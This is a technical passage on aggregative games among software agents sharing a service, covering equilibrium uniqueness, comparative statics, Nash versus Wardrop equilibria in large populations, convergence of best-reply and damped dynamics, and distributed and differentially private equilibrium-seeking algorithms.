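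Strong monotonicity allows at most one equilibrium. If x and y were two different equilibria, each would satisfy the variational inequality with the other as the alternative. Adding the two inequalities would make the left-hand side of the strong monotonicity condition zero or negative, but the condition requires it to be positive whenever x and y differ.

The same argument limits how far a disturbance can move the equilibrium. Suppose the agents' marginal payoffs change by e<sub>1</sub>, …, e<sub>9</sub>. The Euclidean distance between the old and new equilibrium actions is then at most √(e<sub>1</sub>² + … + e<sub>9</sub>²)/μ. When agent 1's requests gained 10 in value, this bound was 10. Agent 1's action rose by 9 and the other eight fell by 1 each, so the actual distance was √89, or about 9.4. The bound guarantees the resilience of the equilibrium actions only against disturbances to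 the payoffs of agents that keep maximising them.

The public-goods game, in which the agents maintain a list of malicious websites, narrowly fails the test. Each agent's marginal payoff is 10 − G, where G is the total number of hours, regardless of how many of those hours are its own. Any division of 10 hours among the agents is therefore an equilibrium, including one in which a single agent does all the work. The left-hand side of the condition is only D², which is zero if hours move from one agent to another without changing the total. An analyst can predict the total but not who contributes. Cornes and Hartley describe a market with the same feature. The price suddenly starts to fall faster when total output reaches 1. In equilibrium, two identical firms produce exactly 1 unit between them, but either may produce anything from a third to two thirds of it.

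A game can also have equilibria with different totals. Suppose nine agents report attacks to each other, and a report is useful only if others corroborate it. Agent i chooses a level of effort x<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 10, and its payoff is x<sub>i</sub>(X − x<sub>i</sub>)/4 − x<sub>i</sub>²/2. Its best response is a quarter of the others' total effort, up to the limit of 10. If nobody else reports, reporting has no value, so zero effort by everyone is an equilibrium. If the other eight each choose 10, the ninth does too, which gives a second equilibrium with a total of 90 and a payoff of 150 per agent. Payoffs are concave, so the standard existence theorem applies, but F is not monotone, because the left-hand side of the monotonicity condition is −900 when evaluated at the two equilibria. A fault that temporarily stops all reporting could leave the agents in the zero-effort equilibrium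 after the fault is gone, because no agent gains by starting to report alone.

The session fee produces several totals for another reason. Besides the equilibrium with seven active agents, there are equilibria with four, five and six. With four, each active agent sends 20 requests and the total is 80. An inactive agent could earn at most 100 before the fee by sending requests, which doesn't cover the fee of 150. Concavity fails here, so the variational inequality, which detects only small improvements, no longer identifies the equilibria.

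### Which way the equilibrium moves

Comparative statics is the study of how an equilibrium changes when the conditions of a game change. In an aggregative game, the direction of this change is not obvious, because if one player increases their activity, the others may cut back, possibly by more than the original increase.

Corchón's 1994 paper gave conditions that rule this out, which he called strong concavity. They ensure a single equilibrium and give every best response a slope between −1 and 0. Players then do less when others do more, but offset only part of the increase. If a new player enters, the total rises, while each existing player does less and earns less.

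Acemoglu and Jensen reach similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. One set of their results requires only strategic substitutes, not concave payoffs or a unique equilibrium. The other requires smooth payoffs that are concave or nearly so, and a condition called local solvability. This condition concerns a player's marginal payoff, written as a function of the player's own action and the total. Wherever the marginal payoff is zero, its slope with respect to the player's own action, with the total held fixed, must not be zero. In the service, the marginal payoff is 100 − X − x and the slope is always −1, so each agent's reply changes smoothly with the total.

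| Change to the service | Guaranteed by strategic substitutes alone | Guaranteed by local solvability | Numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's requests each gain 10 in value | Agent 1 sends more, the others together send less | The total rises | Agent 1 from 10 to 19, the others from 80 to 72, the total from 90 to 91 |
| A tenth agent joins | The existing nine together send less | The total rises | The nine from 90 to 81.8, the total from 90 to 90.9 |
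| All agents' requests each gain 20 in value | No direction | The total rises | The total from 90 to 108 |
| Outside users add 10 requests | The agents' own total falls | The same, if actions are also substitutes | The agents' total from 90 to 81 |

With a tenth agent, the backward reply equation becomes 10 × (100 − X) = X, so X is about 90.9 and each agent sends about 9.1 requests. Each agent's payoff falls from 100 to about 82.6, and the joint payoff falls from 900 to 826. An operator who monitors the load sees it rise by 1%, while each original agent loses about 17% of its payoff. The direction of these changes doesn't depend on the service's exact formula. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in games that meet their conditions for uniqueness, the entry of an active player raises the total. If a higher total is bad for the players, entry also lowers the payoff of every player that was already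 active, even where individual actions could rise or fall.

Under strategic substitutes, entry can lower the total, as the session-fee example shows. Suppose the tenth agent already has a session, so it pays no fee, and values each request at 95 − X. Before it arrives, the highest equilibrium total is 87.5, with seven active agents. Afterwards, only six of the original agents can cover the fee. They send about 13.1 requests each and the newcomer sends about 8.1, so the highest equilibrium total is about 86.9. The lowest equilibrium total also falls, from 80 to 79. Both totals fall because the newcomer displaces an agent that was sending more requests than it does. The original agents' requests fall from 87.5 to 78.75 at the highest equilibrium, as the results for substitutes require.

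The same results explain why outside help can achieve little. If the operator spends 4 hours on the list of malicious websites, the agents reduce their total from 10 hours to 6, and the list is no better than before. Acemoglu and Jensen prove that, in a general model of public goods, more public provision lowers total private contributions as long as people spend some of any extra income on themselves. In the example, the agents offset the operator's work completely because an agent's marginal payoff depends only on the total hours, including the operator's.

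Local solvability is most useful for contests, where actions are neither substitutes nor complements. Earlier general results assumed identical contestants, but Acemoglu and Jensen allow them to differ. In the bidding game, the total of all bids rises if the task becomes more valuable to one agent. Any other agent then bids more if its own bid is more than half of the total, and less if it is less than half.

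If a game has several equilibria, the guarantees about the total apply only to the lowest and highest equilibrium totals. In the game of corroborated reports, these are 0 and 90. Suppose the reports become more useful, so that an agent's best response is a third of the others' effort instead of a quarter. Both equilibria stay the same, which is consistent with the theorem because it rules out only a fall. The theorem does not cover whether the agents move from one equilibrium to the other, which depends on how they adjust.

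## Large populations in which each agent counts for little

At the service's Nash equilibrium, each of the nine agents takes into account the delay its own requests cause. An agent among thousands might reasonably skip that calculation, because its requests hardly change the total.

### Agents that ignore their own effect

In a Wardrop equilibrium, each player's action gives it the highest payoff, treating the aggregate as fixed. The concept is named after John Wardrop, who studied road traffic. A driver choosing between two roads, for example, compares the current travel times and ignores the delay that their own car would add.

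An agent in the shared service that treats X as fixed expects a payoff of x × (100 − X). If X is below 100, every further request seems to add to its payoff, so it wants to send as many as it can. If X is above 100, it wants to send none. The total can therefore settle only at X = 100, provided that the agents' limits allow a total that high. At that total, requests add nothing, so every agent's payoff is zero. The agents could divide the 100 requests in many ways, but if they split them equally, each of n agents sends 100/n, which is its Wardrop action.

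| Agents | Requests per agent, Nash | Requests per agent, Wardrop | Total, Nash | Total, Wardrop | Payoff per agent, Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 11.1 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.01 | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 999 | 0.1 | 0.1001 | 99.9 | 100 | 0.01 |

Economists call this outcome perfect competition, in which each firm takes the market price as given. *Evolving Rules* (2025) calls the corresponding action in an aggregative game with identical players an "aggregate-taking strategy". Computer scientists use the same idea as a shortcut in calculations. Cummings and colleagues call a best response to a fixed aggregate an "aggregative best response", and note that earlier papers called it "apparent best response" or "best react".

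### How quickly the two equilibria approach each other

*Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues, 2017) considers games in which the aggregate is the average action of n agents. It assumes that no action is larger than R, and that a change in the average alters a payoff by at most L times the size of the change, where R and L don't depend on n. It proves that every Wardrop equilibrium is then an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than 2RL/n by changing its action alone, because one agent can move the average by at most 2R/n.

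Two sets of actions can be far apart even if no agent gains much by deviating from either, so bounding the distance between them requires a further condition. If payoffs are concave and smooth and the game is strongly monotone with constant μ, the Euclidean distance between the Nash and Wardrop actions is at most L/(μ√n). The disturbance bound from the previous section explains this result, because ignoring its own effect changes an agent's marginal payoff by at most L/n, and n such changes have a combined Euclidean length of at most L/√n. Earlier bounds on this distance covered only congestion games whose population grows by adding identical copies of existing agents, whereas Paccagnan and colleagues allow new agents to differ.

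To apply these bounds to the shared service, let y = n × x, so that X is the average of the agents' y values. Multiplying each payoff by n then gives y × (100 − X). Suppose y can't exceed 200, which limits each agent to about 22 requests when there are nine agents and about 2 when there are 99. Strong monotonicity now holds only with μ = 1/n, so the bound on the distance between actions grows with the population and is useless.

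A separate bound covers payoffs like the service's, in which an agent's action is multiplied by a value that falls steadily as the average rises. It limits the gap between the Nash and Wardrop averages to √(2RL/(μn)), where μ is now the rate at which the value falls. In the service, R and L are both 200 and μ is 1, so the two totals differ by at most 94 with nine agents and 28 with 99, while the true differences are 10 and 1. The bound does not guarantee a difference of 1 or less until there are 80,000 agents. It proves that the totals converge, but it is too loose to replace a direct calculation.

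The bound on individual actions works better if agents have rising costs of their own. If sending y adds y²/2 to an agent's cost, μ is at least 1 for every population. The distance between the Nash and Wardrop actions is then 7.9 with nine agents and 2.5 with 99. The bound gives 67 and 20, so it is again loose, but it shrinks at the same rate as the distance.

### The mean-field limit

An analyst can also replace the large population with an infinite one, in which no single agent affects the aggregate. *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players* studies how Nash equilibria of games with finitely many players converge to a Wardrop equilibrium of a game with a continuum of players.

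In mean-field games, agents also have states that change over time, partly at random. The analyst guesses the future path of the aggregate, works out each agent's best plan for that path, and checks whether the plans together produce it. If they do, each agent can follow its plan without tracking other individual agents. *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle*, by Huang, Caines and Malhamé, extends the method to agents that give different weights to different neighbours. Each agent's plan then depends on its own state and on the others' combined effect on it. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that neither their class of games nor mean-field games includes the other, because their games have no time or randomness but let each agent have its own constraints.

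The infinite-population limit removes each agent's effect on the aggregate. In the service, that effect is the only reason for restraint, and restraint leaves each of the nine agents with 100 instead of zero. The limit also changes how a shared cap works. If the operator caps the total at 95 and eight agents send 90 between them, the ninth may send at most 5. In an infinite population, no single agent can breach the cap, so the cap cannot restrict individual moves in this way.

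For security, the model's most serious limitation is its assumption that one hostile agent can do no damage in the limit. The model therefore can't show how much damage one agent does among nine or 99 others. In *Large Games*, Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) study large but finite populations. They argue that real communities may be too small to treat as a continuum, and that individuals do not always have zero influence.

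### Bounded influence and an algorithm that uses it

*Efficient Nash Computation in Large Population Games with Bounded Influence* (Kearns and Mansour, 2013, first presented in 2002) defines bounded influence for games with two actions per player. The aggregate S lies between 0 and 1. A player's influence is the largest change in S that it can cause by switching its action, over all possible choices by the others, and τ is an upper limit on every player's influence. If S is a candidate's share of n votes, τ is 1/n. A player may still care greatly about its own action. For example, a committed Democrat may hate voting for a Republican even though one vote hardly affects the result.

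Even when each agent has little influence on the aggregate, one agent can greatly affect the others' payoffs if payoffs change abruptly with the aggregate. If a service crashes as soon as more than half of the agents use it, one agent's arrival can eliminate the payoffs of all the others, however many there are. Kearns and Mansour therefore also assume that a change in S alters a payoff by at most ρ times the size of the change. Gradwohl and Kalai combine the two conditions in one measure, the most that one player's action can change another player's payoff.

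The algorithm takes as inputs the formula for S, each player's payoff formulas and a chosen accuracy ε. For example, suppose each of nine agents uses either a shared service or its own slower server. The shared service gives a payoff of 1 − S, where S is the share of agents using it, and an agent's own server always gives 0.25. Then ρ is 1 and τ is 1/9. Let ε be 0.08.

1. Divide the range of S into intervals of width ε/(8ρ). In the example, there are 100 intervals of width 0.01.
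2. For each interval, find every agent's apparent best response to the value of S at the interval's lower end. Every agent chooses the shared service for values below 0.75 and its own server from 0.75 upwards (counting a tie as a choice of its own server).
3. Calculate the value of S that these responses would produce. It is 1 for every interval below 0.75 and 0 for every interval above.
4. If this value lies in the interval that produced it, output the responses. No interval in the example passes this test.
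5. Otherwise, find a boundary between two intervals at which the calculated value drops from above the boundary to below it. Start with the responses for the lower interval and switch agents one at a time to their responses for the upper interval. Stop when S is within τ of the boundary, and output the actions at that point. In the example, the boundary is 0.75, and S reaches 7/9, or about 0.78, after two agents have switched.

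(The printed pseudocode has ρ instead of τ in the last step, but the proof uses τ.)

The last step must succeed because each switch moves S by at most τ, so S can't jump over the region around the boundary. The result is close to an equilibrium because the agents that switch are nearly indifferent at the boundary, while the others have the same apparent best response on both sides of it.

In the example, the algorithm puts seven agents on the shared service. Each earns about 0.22 and could gain 0.03 by moving to its own server. With six agents on the service, no agent could gain by switching, so the algorithm's output is one agent away from the exact equilibrium.

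Kearns and Mansour guarantee that no agent can gain more than 3τρ + ε. More computing time can make ε as small as desired, but 3τρ depends on the game. If τ is 1/n and ρ is 1, 3τρ is about 0.33 for nine agents, 0.03 for 99 and 0.003 for 999. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee is thus almost useless for nine agents but useful for 999. The running time grows polynomially with n, 1/ε and ρ, whereas a full payoff table grows exponentially with n.

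### How many replies it takes

Agents can also approach an equilibrium without a central calculation, by switching to best responses one at a time. *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games* (Babichenko, 2013) presents such a process for games in which each player has two actions and little influence, and players' identities don't matter. With n players, the process reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in at most c × n × log n steps, where c is a constant.

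His 2018 paper, *Fast Convergence of Best-Reply Dynamics in Aggregative Games*, gives a process for aggregative games with small influence that also reaches an approximate equilibrium in a nearly linear number of steps, on the order of n × log n for n agents, and shows that this bound is tight. Going from nine agents to 99 multiplies n × log n by 23, so each agent needs about twice as many revisions on average. The process may leave the approximate equilibria again, but the share of time it spends away from them shrinks exponentially as n grows.

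The number of steps grows faster with accuracy than with the number of agents, n. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) reports that it grows with n × log n/ε², and that the gain still available to an agent is proportional to ε. Halving that gain therefore takes four times as many steps. These bounds apply to a process that Babichenko designed for the purpose, and agents that adjust in other ways may take longer or never settle.

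### Changes in the order of play and in information

So far, all agents have chosen their actions without seeing what the others do. Software agents, however, may act at different times, see partial traffic figures, exchange messages or revise their choices. *Large Robust Games* (Kalai, 2004) showed that equilibria of games with many players persist under a wide range of such changes.

In an example from an earlier draft, Kalai (2002) lets each player choose between two computers. Each player is equally likely to prefer either one and knows only its own preference. It earns 0.1 for choosing its favourite plus 0.9 times the share of other players who make the same choice. Every player choosing its favourite is an equilibrium, because each expects the others to split evenly.

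With two players, this equilibrium fails if one moves first. If the first player chooses the computer that the second doesn't favour, the second earns 0.9 by matching that choice and 0.1 by choosing its own favourite. In larger populations, a player who sees everyone else's choice wants to switch only if fewer than 4/9 of the others chose its favourite. The probability of this is about 36% with nine players, 13% with 99 and 0.02% with 999.

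Kalai's theorem covers games with finitely many actions and types of player, where a type is a player's private information, such as its favourite computer. Players' types must be statistically independent. A player's payoff may depend on the other players only through the share of players with each combination of type and action, and must change only slightly when these shares change slightly. For any ε > 0, the probability that some player in a game of n players could ever gain more than ε by leaving its equilibrium strategy is then at most A × B<sup>n</sup>, where A and B are constants and B is less than 1. This bound holds whatever the order of moves, and even if players receive leaked information, make commitments, talk to each other or revise their choices.

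The proof first considers players who see everything after the game and may then revise their choices. In a large population, the outcome is almost always close to what they expected, so they rarely have much to gain by changing them. Partial information during the game also rarely gives players a reason to change, because a player who expects a large gain must believe that an unusual outcome is fairly likely, and evidence for that belief is rare.

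The condition on payoffs excludes games in which everybody follows one individual. In Kalai's counterexample, one expert chooses the computer it prefers, and all the others want only to match the expert. If the others cannot see the expert's choice, they may as well choose at random. If the expert moves first and they can see its choice, they all copy the expert instead, even in a population of millions.

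Independence matters just as much, as Gradwohl and Kalai show with a game about going out. About a third of the players want to go out only if fewer than half of the population does. The rest have all learned whether tonight's television programme is good, and they stay at home if it is and go out if it isn't. So either at least about two thirds of the population goes out or at most about a third does. Players in the uninformed group will regret their choice in one of these two cases, and a larger population doesn't help them. Later work weakened the condition to independence between each pair of players, but the example violates even that. (Whether AI agents are independent enough to count as many is a question for a later section.)

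Kalai's notion of survival is also weak in that players' plans need not remain optimal after somebody deviates, as he acknowledges. Suppose agent 1 in the shared service moves first and the other eight see its choice. If they send 10 requests each whatever agent 1 does, its best choice is still 10, so the equilibrium survives in Kalai's sense. But if they respond in their own interest, agent 1 can send 50 requests, the others cut back to about 5.6 each, and agent 1's payoff rises from 100 to about 278. Kalai argues that this weakness matters less in large populations, and gives a game with two million players in which at least a million must deviate before any follower's plan stops being optimal, whereas in the service one deviation is enough. A limit on requests reduces the first mover's advantage. If each of 99 agents can send at most 200/99 requests, moving first raises an agent's payoff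 only from 1 to about 2.

The theorem covers changes to the rules but not players who abandon their equilibrium strategies through error or malice. Fault tolerance and a strategically robust version of Wardrop equilibrium, both discussed later, address that problem.

### When a small error is a large share of the payoff

The ε in all these results is an absolute amount of payoff, so it does not account for how much an agent earns. A gain of 1 is small for an agent that earns 100 and large for one that earns 1.

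Suppose all n agents in the shared service play the Wardrop action of 100/n requests. For any one agent, the others send 100 − 100/n in total, so its best response is half of the remaining 100/n, or 50/n. If it alone switches to that, its requests are worth 50/n each, and its payoff rises from zero to 2,500/n².

| Agents | Gain from leaving the Wardrop action | Nash payoff | Gain as a share of the Nash payoff |
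|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30.9 | 100 | 31% |
| 99 | 0.26 | 1 | 26% |
| 999 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 25% |

The gain shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it always stays above a quarter of the Nash payoff. Changing the units by multiplying all payoffs by n leaves this ratio the same. The general bound of Paccagnan and colleagues is even less reassuring relative to the Nash payoff. With the limit of 200/n requests per agent, it allows a gain of up to 80,000/n² in the original units. That is 988 for nine agents and 8.2 for 99, or roughly ten and eight times the Nash payoff.

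In other games, a small absolute error is also a small relative error. When agents choose between the shared service and their own server, each earns about 0.25 at equilibrium, regardless of how many agents there are. For 99 agents, the algorithm's output leaves a possible gain of 0.008, or about 3% of that payoff. The shared service is different because its capacity stays fixed while more agents compete for it.

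Whether to use an absolute or a relative measure depends on what would make an agent change its action. If revising its plan lowers an agent's payoff by 1 unit, none of the 99 agents will leave the Wardrop action for a gain of 0.26. A program that loses no payoff by recalculating its best response will leave for any gain.

The choice of measure also affects how much harm a single hostile agent seems to do. If one of 999 agents doubles its requests at the Nash equilibrium, the load rises by only 0.1% and each honest agent loses 0.01. That loss is the honest agent's entire payoff, however, and honest agents also lose their entire payoff when one of nine agents doubles its requests.

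## How agents reach an equilibrium, and when they fail to

A game can have exactly one equilibrium that its players never reach. Suppose the operator of the shared service publishes the total load once a minute. Each of the nine agents subtracts its own requests from this figure and switches to the best response to what the others have just sent. If all nine send 10 requests, nothing changes. But if all nine send 11, each agent sees 88 requests from the others and cuts back to 6. A minute later each sees 48 and goes up to 26. The requests per agent are then

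11, 6, 26, 0, 50, 0, 50, …

and the total load ends up swinging between 0 and 450. At 450, each request is worth −350 and each agent loses 17,500. Averaged over the cycle, an agent loses 8,750 a minute, whereas the equilibrium would pay it 100.

### Why simultaneous best responses overshoot

If every agent sends 10 + d requests, the other eight together send 80 + 8d, and each agent's best response is (100 − 80 − 8d)/2 = 10 − 4d. Each round therefore multiplies the deviation d by −4. Every agent tries to offset half of the others' excess without allowing for the others doing the same.

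With n agents, the multiplier is −(n − 1)/2. For two agents it is −1/2, so deviations die out. For three it is −1, so if they all start at 26 requests, one above their equilibrium of 25, they alternate between 24 and 26 forever. With four or more agents, deviations grow. The economist Theocharis published this result for Cournot's model in 1960. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) credit him with the first study of stability in that model, but according to Puu (2006), the economist Palander had made the same argument about twenty years earlier.

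Both men considered only small deviations from equilibrium. Puu (2008) points out that straight-line best responses must stop at zero, since a firm can't supply a negative amount. This is why the swings in the service stop growing once they reach 0 and 50. A limit on requests makes the swings smaller but doesn't end them. If each agent can send at most 11, for example, the agents alternate between 11 and 6.

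The trouble arises because the agents all act on the same figure at the same moment. If they instead take turns, each seeing the current total, the first goes from 11 to 6, the second to 8.5 and the third to 9.75. After one turn each, the total is about 89. Further turns bring every agent to 10, because each move raises the potential described earlier. However, somebody has to organise the turns, and a round takes nine times as long.

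Differences between agents can also help the system settle. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium*, a 2011 working paper, models markets where some firms respond to the last round and others follow different rules, with Theocharis's threshold of three firms as a special case. In the service, if seven agents always send 10 requests and only two react, the multiplier is −1/2 and the total settles. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) finds that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors may even widen the range of conditions under which the equilibrium is stable.

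### Moving only part of the way

The standard fix is damping, in which each agent moves only a fraction a of the way from its current action to its best response. In the service, a deviation d then becomes (1 − a)d − 4ad = (1 − 5a)d. The deviation shrinks if a is below 0.4.

| Round | All the way | Fraction 0.4 | Fraction 0.3 | Fraction 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 |
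| 2 | 26 | 11 | 10.25 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9.88 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 11 | 10.06 | 10 |

With a = 0.2, the agents reach the equilibrium in one round only because all nine start with the same number of requests. Suppose agent 1 starts at 19 and the others at 10. After one round, the total is exactly 90, its equilibrium value, but agent 1 still sends 17.2 requests and the others 9.1 each. The gap between them shrinks by 10% per round, so agent 1 needs 42 rounds to come within 0.1 of its equilibrium action. An operator who watches only the total load would think the system had settled after the first round.

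The general condition for identical agents depends on how strongly they react. Let s be the amount by which an agent's best response falls when the others together add one request, which is 1/2 in the service. Each round multiplies a deviation common to all n agents by 1 − a(1 + (n − 1)s), and a difference between two agents by 1 − a(1 − s). Play settles near the equilibrium if both multipliers lie between −1 and 1. This requires s < 1 and

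a < 2/(1 + (n − 1)s).

If s is above 1, differences between agents grow however small the fraction is. If agents have different best-response functions, the analyst collects the slopes of all best responses in a matrix. If every eigenvalue of that matrix has a real part below 1, agents that start close enough to the equilibrium converge to it when the fraction is small enough.

The largest safe fraction falls from 0.4 with nine agents to 0.04 with 99 and 0.004 with 999, so an agent needs to know roughly how many others are reacting. The fraction 0.2 is ideal for nine identical agents, but with 19 the load swings forever, and with 20 or more the swings grow. A population can therefore become unstable because new agents join, even if they behave exactly like the old ones.

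Whether the service recovers from a short disturbance also depends on damping. Suppose one agent sends 20 requests for a minute, then goes back to 10 and stays there. If the other eight switch fully to their best responses each time, they send 5 requests each, then 27.5, then alternate between 0 and 45, and the service never recovers. If they move only a fifth of the way each time, they send 9, then 9.9, then 9.99, returning towards 10.

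In the game of corroborated reports, an agent's best response is a quarter of the others' total effort, and no amount of damping stabilises the zero-effort equilibrium. If all nine agents put in a small effort d, the best response is 2d, so effort grows whatever fraction of the way they move towards it. Without damping, each agent's effort goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then the limit of 10. The instability is useful here because the agents stay at zero only if nobody makes any effort, and a small push moves them to the better equilibrium.

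A gradient step is closely related to damping. The agent changes its action by its marginal payoff times a small number, the step size. In the service, the marginal payoff is twice the distance from the agent's action to its best response, so a step size of 0.1 is equivalent to damping with a fraction of 0.2. For strongly monotone games, gradient steps converge from any starting point if the step size is below 2μ/ℓ², where μ is the monotonicity constant and ℓ is an upper bound on how quickly the marginal payoffs change. In the service, μ is 1 and ℓ is 10, so this condition guarantees convergence for step sizes below 0.02, although the true limit is 0.2.

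### When agents cannot see the total

In the algorithm of Koshal and colleagues, agents exchange messages with their neighbours instead of relying on an operator to publish the load. Agent i keeps its action x<sub>i</sub> and an estimate v<sub>i</sub> of the average action. At the start, v<sub>i</sub> equals x<sub>i</sub>. Each round has three steps.

1. The agent receives its neighbours' estimates and takes a weighted average of them and its own.
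2. It multiplies this average by the number of agents to get an estimated total, and takes a gradient step as if that total were correct. If the step leads outside its permitted range, it goes to the nearest permitted action.
3. It adds the change in its own action to the averaged estimate. The result is its new v<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose the nine agents form a ring, and each gives a weight of one third to itself and to each neighbour. Agent 1 starts at 19 requests and the others at 10, so the true total is 99. After averaging, agents 9, 1 and 2 estimate the average at 13, which implies a total of 117, while the other six still estimate a total of 90. With a step size of 0.1, agent 1 drops to 15.4 and its two neighbours drop to 7.3. The other six stay at 10 because their estimates don't yet reflect agent 1's higher number of requests.

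After the third step, agent 1's estimate is 9.4, its neighbours' are 10.3 and the rest are 10. These add up to 90, which is also the new true total. This always happens. Individual estimates may be wrong, but their average equals the true average action in every round, provided that the weights each agent gives and the weights each agent receives both sum to 1. Averaging then only has to remove the disagreement between agents. (The argument also assumes honest messages; a later section deals with false ones.)

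Koshal and colleagues prove that the actions converge to the equilibrium and the estimates to the true aggregate, under these assumptions:

- Each agent's permitted actions form a bounded range without gaps, and payoffs are smooth and concave in the agent's own action.
- The game is strictly monotone. This is weaker than strong monotonicity, because the left-hand side of that condition only has to be positive.
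- An agent's marginal payoff changes at most in proportion to the aggregate.
- Links between agents may come and go, but the links that appear within any Q consecutive rounds connect everybody, for some fixed Q.
- The weights satisfy the condition on sums, and no weight on an active link falls below a fixed positive number.
- Step sizes never increase. They add up to infinity, so that agents can travel any distance, but their squares have a finite sum, so that errors die out. Steps proportional to 1/(k + 1)<sup>b</sup> in round k work if b is above 0.5 and at most 1.

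The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, and the paper says only that poor connections slow it. The paper's bound on how fast disagreement fades is very loose. For the ring, the bound takes about 670 rounds to halve, while the actual disagreement halves roughly every four rounds if the actions stay fixed.

A second version needs no common clock. Each agent wakes up at random times and contacts one neighbour. The two average their estimates and update their actions while the other agents wait.

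### How fast the newer algorithms are

The best rate in this literature is linear convergence, which means the error shrinks by at least a constant factor every round. *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that several earlier algorithms achieve it on balanced networks, where every agent's information carries equal weight in the long run. The paper's algorithm covers unbalanced networks, in which some agents have more listeners than others and plain averaging would tilt the estimates towards them. Each agent corrects for this by also estimating how much weight every agent has.

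With a constant step size, the algorithm approaches the equilibrium at a linear rate but may not reach it exactly. More rounds of messages between gradient steps reduce the bound on the remaining error but increase traffic. With a step size of 1/(k + 1)<sup>r</sup>, where r lies between 1/2 and 1, the algorithm converges to the exact equilibrium, and the squared distance falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/(k + 1)<sup>2r−1</sup>. If r is 0.9, reducing this bound tenfold takes about 18 times as many steps. Both results require strong monotonicity. The correction for unequal weights also requires each agent to pass on a list with one number per agent, so every message has nine thousand entries if there are nine thousand agents. In the original algorithm of Koshal and colleagues, each agent sends a single estimate of the aggregate.

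Agents converge much more slowly in games that are monotone but not strictly monotone, such as the public-goods game with the list of malicious websites. *Fast Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Monotone Games* (2025), which is not limited to aggregative games, claims the first convergence rate for distributed algorithms in this case. After t rounds, the average of the actions so far is an approximate equilibrium, and the amount an agent could gain by changing only its own action is at most proportional to 1/t<sup>1/4−ε</sup>, where ε is a small positive number. Halving this bound takes slightly more than 16 times as many rounds.

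### A mediator that only gives advice

A competitor could use these messages to work out an agent's payoff function. In the first round of the loop above, the estimate an agent sends is its own action, and its later messages partly reflect every change it makes to that action.

One remedy is for agents to share all their information with a single trusted party, which reveals almost none of it to the others. Cummings and colleagues design a mediator to which each agent reports its payoff function. The mediator computes an approximate equilibrium and privately suggests an action to each agent. It cannot check the reports or enforce the suggestions, so agents may lie to it or ignore it.

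The mediator protects agents through joint differential privacy. If agent i changes its report and the other agents keep theirs the same, the probability of any set of suggestions the others might receive can rise by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>, plus a small allowance δ. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, the maximum rise is about 10%. So even if all the other agents pool their suggestions, they learn little about agent i's payoff function. The guarantee doesn't cover agent i's own suggestion, because that has to fit agent i's payoff.

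The same property makes honesty worthwhile. A lie hardly affects what the others do, so its main effect is to give the liar advice that suits somebody else's payoff function. If, with probability at least 1 − β, the mediator's output is an equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than α by deviating, then no agent can gain more than α + 2(2ε + β + δ) by lying, disobeying or staying away. Each agent's small influence on the aggregate isn't enough to guarantee this, because when a game has several equilibria, one report could make an ordinary algorithm switch from one to another, changing everybody's advice.

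Like Kearns and Mansour's algorithm, the mediator searches for an aggregate that the agents would reproduce by responding to it. If several qualify, it picks the best by a chosen linear measure, such as the lowest total load. It protects privacy by adding random noise when it makes this choice and when it calculates each agent's action.

Privacy reduces accuracy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if there is a single aggregate and each agent can move it by at most 1/n, the noise adds an error of about 1/√(nε), and the incentive to lie grows with ε. The two balance when ε is about 1/n<sup>1/3</sup>, which makes the total error about 1/n<sup>1/3</sup> too. For 999 agents that is 0.1, on a scale where payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Kearns and Mansour's algorithm, which has no privacy, guarantees an error of about 0.003 for the same number of agents when each has two actions. The published constants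 are so large that the private algorithm's guarantee is informative only above roughly a billion agents, though they are probably far from the best possible.

Cummings and colleagues use a market maker, who sets the prices of several securities, as the mediator. Each net purchase moves a price by 1/λ, where the market maker chooses λ. A high λ gives traders little influence over prices and so little reason to lie, but the market maker's worst-case loss on each security can be as high as λ/16.

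### Noise without a mediator

If no party is trustworthy enough to see every payoff function, agents can add noise to their own messages. But an iterative algorithm sends messages in every round, and each one leaks a little private information. If the noise stays constant, the total leak grows without limit, but enough noise to prevent this can keep the agents away from the equilibrium. *Differentially private Nash equilibrium seeking for networked aggregative games* (2019) presents an algorithm that allows some inaccuracy. The bound on its expected squared distance from the equilibrium stays above zero however long it runs.

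In *Differentially-private Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games with Guaranteed Convergence*, Wang and Nedić avoid this by gradually reducing agents' influence on each other. Their loop resembles that of Koshal and colleagues, with two changes. Each agent adds fresh random noise to its estimate before sending it. It then moves its own estimate towards its neighbours' noisy ones by a weight γ that shrinks each round, so later noise has less effect.

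When agent 1 compares its estimate with agent 2's, it uses the noisy versions of both. Whatever this comparison adds to agent 1's estimate, it subtracts from agent 2's. The noise therefore cancels when the estimates are summed, so the average estimate still equals the average action. Wang and Nedić prove that the actions converge to the exact equilibrium with probability 1 if the game is strictly monotone and the step size λ shrinks sufficiently faster than γ. For example, λ can be proportional to 1/k and γ to 1/k<sup>0.9</sup>. The noise can then grow over time, up to about k<sup>0.3</sup>.

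Convergence is slow. In strongly monotone games, the squared distance from the equilibrium falls in proportion to λ/γ, which is 1/k<sup>0.1</sup> in this example. At that rate, reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many rounds. With γ proportional to 1/k<sup>0.6</sup>, it takes about 316 times as many, but the noise can then grow only up to about k<sup>0.1</sup>. Exact convergence is therefore reached only in the long run, and an agent that must act within a few hundred rounds still trades accuracy for privacy.

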